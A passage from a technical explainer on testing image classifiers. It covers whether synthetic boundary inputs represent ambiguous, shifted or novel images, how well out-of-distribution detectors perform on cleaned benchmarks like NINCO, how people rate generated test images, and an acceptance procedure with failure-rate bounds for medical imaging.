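| A deliberate attack | A scan altered to hide a tumour | Yes, if the attack stops just across the boundary |

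### Ambiguous images of known classes

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about ambiguity. It studies FixMatch, which trains a network on a few labelled images and on the network's own predictions for unlabelled ones, ignoring predictions with less than 95% confidence. Jiang and colleagues took a CIFAR-100 network halfway through training, when it had seen only two labelled images per class, and compared the images FixMatch accepted with those it rejected among all 50,000 in the training set.

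For each image they computed the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{distance to the average of the true class}}{\text{distance to the average of the nearest other class}},$$

using cosine distances between feature vectors. An image at a distance of 0.2 from its own class and 0.4 from the nearest other class has a ratio of 0.5. At a ratio of 1, the two classes are equally close. Rejected images had a mean ratio of 1.006 and a median of 0.985, compared with 0.565 and 0.425 for accepted images. The typical rejected image was therefore about as close to a wrong class as to its own.

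This result supports using boundary inputs to represent ambiguous images, since both tend to lie where two classes compete. Part of it is expected, because the top probability falls as the two leading logits approach each other. The ratio is still a partly independent check, because it uses true labels and feature distances instead of confidence. However, a mean ratio near 1 doesn't show that every rejected image is near the boundary, since half the images could have a ratio of 0.6 and the other half 1.4. A fully trained classifier might also reject images for different reasons than a classifier trained with two labels per class.

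The study doesn't support using boundary inputs to represent novel images, because every image in it belonged to one of the 100 known classes. An image of a new class has no true-class average, so its ratio can't be computed. The study also covered only real images, and Karimi and colleagues found that their synthetic boundary inputs occupied a different region of feature space from real ones.

Low confidence alone is a poor way to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. In the benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues, the softmax score separated correctly classified ImageNet images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but only 67.70% for misclassified ImageNet images. GRAM, which uses relationships between activations, scored 89.67% for correctly classified images and 89.66% for misclassified ones. A softmax threshold tuned on boundary inputs may detect ambiguous images well, but the images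 it rejects aren't necessarily unfamiliar.

### Changed conditions

Blur or poor lighting can remove the details that distinguish two classes, which would move images towards a boundary. Khaitan and Banerjee provide indirect evidence for this by applying their measure of class separation to ImageNet-R, a collection of stylised pictures of ImageNet classes. Separation fell from 0.365 on ordinary ImageNet images to 0.064 on ImageNet-R for InceptionV3, from 0.227 to 0.078 for ResNet-50, and from 0.121 to 0.034 for a vision transformer.

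But in an untrained InceptionV3, separation rose from 0.008 to 0.026, so some of the change may come from the pictures themselves, or from ImageNet-R having fewer classes, rather than from anything the network learned. Stylised pictures are also very different from blurred mammograms.

A new sensor might instead shift all the images in the same direction. Suppose a typical class B image measures −1.5 in the earlier two-class example, where the logit is $z = 3x$. If a new scanner adds 3 to every measurement, that image moves to 1.5 and the classifier gives class A a probability of 98.9%. The image is now well past the boundary, so a test with boundary inputs would miss it. If the tester has some real images, applying the expected change to them is a better test. Blur is easy to simulate, but for a new scanner the tester will probably need images from the machine itself.

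### New classes that look familiar

New classes often don't fall between known ones, which makes boundary inputs less useful for detecting novelty. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) tested classifiers on unknown classes from the same subject as the known ones, such as 100 known and 100 unknown bird species. They used a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer. Among the unknown images to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence, they counted how many each detector accepted. The detectors included their own, EGUR-A.

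| Test | Known images rejected, softmax | Confident unknown images accepted, softmax | Known images rejected, EGUR-A | Confident unknown images accepted, EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 23.8% | 44.2% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 47.5% | 86.9% | 69.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, hard unknown classes | 26.3% | 76.3% | 23.8% | 33.6% |

If one class has a probability of at least 90%, its logit exceeds every other logit by at least $\log 9$, or about 2.2. In a boundary input, the two largest logits are almost equal. A threshold that rejects only boundary inputs would therefore accept all of these confident unknown images.

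The table leaves out the unknown images with lower confidence, but the bird results allow an estimate of their share. The softmax detector accepted 16.3% of all unknown birds and 44.2% of the confident ones. Its threshold must have been above 90%, or it would have accepted every confident image. All the accepted birds were therefore in the confident group, so that group must have been about 37% of the unknown birds (16.3/44.2). The other 63% had lower confidence, and some of them may well have been near a boundary. Boundary inputs could represent the birds near a boundary, but not the confident 37%.

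The system still accepted unknown images when it used a better feature extractor. For aircraft, replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised the share of known images that the system accepted and classified correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%. It also raised the share of confidently classified unknown images that the system accepted, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

EGUR-A tests whether there is enough evidence to assign an image to its predicted class. Its checks include whether another class is almost as close, as with boundary inputs, and whether the image is close enough to real training images of the predicted class. The second check can catch a new kind of bird even when no other known class is close. EGUR-A combines these checks with a measure of how poorly the image fits the training features overall. All of this requires training features. The low acceptance rate for unknown aircraft also came with a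 70% rejection rate for known ones.

*DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that OOD images that a network assigns to the same class often form clusters of their own. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, confidently classified many plant pictures as "common sorrel horse". Boundary inputs between horses and other animals would be unlikely to reveal this error.

### Unrelated images and attacks

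Unrelated images can land almost anywhere in feature space, including where the classifier is very confident. Noise and blank images are easy to make without data and are better than boundary inputs for finding gross faults. Bitterwolf and colleagues used such images as "unit tests" in *In or Out?*, with each kind designed to expose a specific weakness, such as a failure to notice a broken camera. Many detectors did poorly on them, particularly methods that did well on natural photographs. A good result on one type of test therefore doesn't show that a detector would do well on the other.

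The benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues also supports this. It grouped eight OOD datasets into near, far, extreme and synthetic. A dataset's group explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the network, the detector or the combination of the two. Near-OOD images were the hardest to detect.

Deliberate attacks match boundary inputs more closely, since DeepFool is itself an attack. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, argue that generators which perturb the pixels of existing images mainly imitate a malicious attacker. They consider such generators more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because similar corruptions seldom occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions. But an attacker can keep changing the image past the boundary until the classifier is confident. The attacker also starts from a real image,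 so the tester should do the same once real images are available.

### Do people recognise generated test images?

Software-testing researchers have asked people to judge generated images. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's subject area. For an animal classifier, a picture of a car is not valid, but a digitally altered picture of a dog can be, even if it looks unrealistic, as long as people still recognise the dog.

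"When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs" tested five generators on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The validators judged 84% of the generated inputs valid, but they agreed with the human assessors only 78% of the time, so the 84% is not the share that people judged valid. Both validators use autoencoders trained on the classifier's own training data and flag images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A tester who has only the classifier's weights therefore can't build them. Even valid images did not always keep the label of the image they started from.

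Later studies report very different rates. *DILLEMA* (2025) edits real pictures with language and diffusion models. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) varies truncation, which pulls a generator's random input towards the average, making its images more typical. Its assessors judged only images that changed the classifier's answer.

| Study | Images judged | Result |
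|---|---|---|
| *DILLEMA* | 300 edited ImageNet photographs | 299 kept their label |
| *DILLEMA* | Driving scenes, checking the road | 98.9% valid |
| *DILLEMA* | Driving scenes, checking pedestrians | 84.6% valid, from 13 usable questions |
| *Latent Regularization* | MNIST digits without truncation | 44% valid (11 of 25) |
| *Latent Regularization* | MNIST digits with the best truncation setting | 80% valid |

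The MNIST rates are imprecise because each is based on only 25 images. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 24% to 65% for the first rate and from 59% to 93% for the second. Slightly stronger truncation gave 68%, only three images fewer than the best setting. Two assessors made all the judgements and settled disagreements by discussion.

These rates are probably higher than a tester should expect from inverting a classifier. *DILLEMA* starts from real photographs, and the truncation study uses a generative model trained on example images. Inverted images are made without real photographs or such a model.

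Boundary inputs also need a different rating form. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) asks people whether an image keeps its label and how realistic it looks. They can answer "unsure" about the label, and the paper treats a high share of these answers as a bad sign. For a boundary input between a 3 and an 8, "it could be either" is the desired answer, while "I can't see a digit" means the generator has failed. A form that offers only "valid", "invalid" and "unsure" would group these two answers together, so the form for boundary inputs should let people name two possible classes or say that no class fits.

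Judging thousands of images takes time. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reduces the work by combining several image-comparison measures with human labels for selected images. It found that the measures mostly gave different information, so a tester automating part of the check shouldn't rely on only one.

### Results on cleaned images of new classes

A test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs images that contain no objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. In the Places set, 59.5% of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. The figure was 41.6% for SSB-hard, a set of classes chosen to be close to ImageNet's, and 2.5% for a set of iNaturalist plants.

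Counting an accepted image as an error when it contains a known object penalises good detectors. In one set, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector had supposedly accepted by mistake contained known objects.

To avoid this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images from 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, using a network's five most likely ImageNet classes as a reminder, and left out ambiguous cases. Across many networks, most of the eleven detectors they tested had difficulty consistently beating the plain softmax score on these images.

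More recent results show how much harder near-OOD images still are to detect. Wu and colleagues tested detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted when each detector accepts 95% of ImageNet images. ASH-S prunes and rescales the network's activations, and CADRef compares an image's features with those of its predicted class.

| Detector | iNaturalist | NINCO | SSB-hard |
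|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.73% | 75.94% | 84.54% |
| Energy | 53.96% | 77.63% | 83.87% |
| ASH-S | 11.49% | 65.02% | 82.53% |
| CADRef | 16.08% | 64.89% | 78.79% |
| DynProto | 2.14% | 46.72% | 49.50% |

On iNaturalist, ASH-S accepted about a fifth as many OOD images as the softmax score. On NINCO it accepted 65%, and on SSB-hard it was hardly better than softmax. A tester who saw only the iNaturalist results would greatly overestimate how well ASH-S rejects OOD images.

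If 41.6% of the SSB-hard images contain known objects, a detector that accepts 95% of those and rejects everything else would still score about 40% in the SSB-hard column. DynProto with CLIP scored 37.51%, so further reductions on the uncleaned set might not be improvements. The same contamination could affect the ImageNet result from Chen, Xiao and Fang, whose unknown images came from SSB-hard. Their bird and aircraft results are therefore safer evidence.

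DynProto does better by learning from the images it receives. For each known class, it stores the features of incoming images that look unfamiliar, groups similar ones and averages each group. It then compares new images with these averages and with the averages of the real training classes. This approach depends on seeing enough unfamiliar images. With ImageNet as the known data and textures as the OOD images, DynProto accepted 4.1% of the OOD images when they outnumbered familiar ones by 100 to 1, but 67% of them when only about one image in 500 was OOD. Adding some Gaussian noise images to the stream reduced this to 39%, which is still a high error rate. The noise images helped because their very low scores kept familiar images out of the store of unfamiliar ones. Synthetic inputs can therefore help tune a detector even if they don't resemble the images it receives in deployment.

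The best type of detector also depends on the network and on how far the images have shifted. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that scores based on the margin between classes were strongest for near-OOD images on convolutional networks. Scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading methods mostly measured how badly the features fit the directions found in the training data.

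The result for convolutional networks gives some support to boundary inputs, since it suggests that many near-OOD images have small margins. But these rankings use measures from failure detection, which may also reward detecting misclassified images of known classes. The result also doesn't help with images of new classes that the classifier labels with high confidence.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used eight measurements of a network's last layer to predict which detectors would suit it. When they trained the predictor on one architecture and applied it to another, it came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest fixed choice did. Three of the measurements use only the classifier's weights, while the other five need the average features of each training class. A developer could publish all eight with the network without releasing any images.

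### What no detector can guarantee

Without some assumption about which unfamiliar images will arrive, even a better benchmark can't rule out that a detector will accept all of them. The detector may accept some region of image space that the training images never occupied, and all the unfamiliar images could come from that region.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) treats the problem formally. It asks when an algorithm that trains only on ID data can approach the best possible result for every problem in a given family. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the overall risk of a classifier $h$ is

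$$R(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

One lemma states that if the problem is learnable, then

$$\min_h R(h) = (1-\pi)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

A single classifier has to be able to perform both tasks as well as two classifiers that each specialize in one. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, which the classifiers may approach without reaching.)

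This fails whenever ID and OOD images overlap. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD, and 10% of the images in each group are indistinguishable from images in the other. A classifier that accepts these shared images can avoid all ID errors, and one that rejects them can avoid all OOD errors, so the right side of the equation is 0. But any single classifier gets at least 5% of all inputs wrong, so the left side is 0.05.

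Removing the overlap doesn't guarantee that OOD detection is learnable. For one family of problems without overlap, the paper proves that it is learnable only if the algorithm can choose from every possible classifier, except perhaps the one that labels every input OOD. A network with a fixed number of weights can represent only a tiny fraction of these classifiers.

A hospital could argue that it only needs a detector for the images its own equipment and staff are likely to send, not a guarantee against every conceivable image. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector, provided that the hospital states its assumptions and tests them. For example, the hospital might assume that most unrelated images will be X-rays of other body parts. It can then test the detector on a few hundred archived chest and hand X-rays, and check later whether the unrelated images that arrive fit this assumption.

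Public datasets can help test such assumptions for an ImageNet classifier. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists NINCO and ImageNet-OOD (31,807 images from 637 classes) for testing new classes, and ImageNet-A for testing known classes under changed conditions. Testers should report results for the two kinds separately, since a detector that rejects ImageNet-A images may be rejecting inputs that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

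### An acceptance procedure

Before relying on boundary inputs or on a reject option tuned with them, a tester can work through five steps:

1. Collect unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will run. They should cover every machine and site, over a long enough period to include ordinary variation.
2. Compare their features with those of the generated inputs.
3. Have people label a sample.
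4. Reset the rejection threshold using the labelled ID images.
5. Test the complete system on new labelled images, then keep monitoring it in use.

The second step can use a nearest-neighbour comparison, which needs no labels. Boundary inputs are meant to represent only ambiguous images, so the tester first selects the deployment images with the smallest gaps between their two highest logits. Suppose the tester selects 400, splits them into two groups of 200, and generates 200 boundary inputs for the same pairs of classes. For each image in the first group, the tester then finds the nearest feature vector among those of the second group and the boundary inputs. If the boundary inputs followed the same distribution as the real images, about 100 of the 200 nearest neighbours would be synthetic. If only 5 are, the network represents the two kinds of image differently.

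All images of one patient should go into the same group, because otherwise the nearest neighbour may be another picture of that patient. Generated inputs can match the deployment data well without looking real, as the metamers showed. If they match poorly, that is a good reason not to use them to set a threshold, though they may still expose faults.

The labelling step needs two samples. A random sample of all incoming images shows how common each kind of problem is. A second sample, chosen for high unfamiliarity scores or small logit gaps, contains more problem images for the same labelling effort. Reviewers should sort both samples into the kinds described above and look for known classes anywhere in the image, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did. New classes that the classifier labels confidently will mostly be missing from the second sample, so reviewers are most likely to find them in the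 random one.

The final test should use images that played no part in setting the threshold. Suppose the system accepts 300 independent images and reviewers find that it classified all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among accepted images is below about 1%. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 images without a failure.

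The bound assumes that the test results are independent. Screening usually produces four mammograms per patient, so 300 images may come from 75 people. If all four images of a patient always succeed or fail together, the test has only 75 independent results and the bound is 3.9%. The bound also applies to the average failure rate over the mix of images in the test. If 30 of the 300 came from a new scanner, the bound for that scanner alone is 9.5%.

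Once the system is in use, the share of rejected images can reveal some changes quickly. If the system normally rejects 5% of images, the standard error for a batch of 1,000 is about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise to 9% is very unlikely to be chance. But a new class that the classifier accepts confidently won't raise this rate, so reviewers need to keep labelling a small random sample of accepted images. After a change of scanner or patient population, the hospital should repeat the labelled test, because the old bound applies only to images from before the change.
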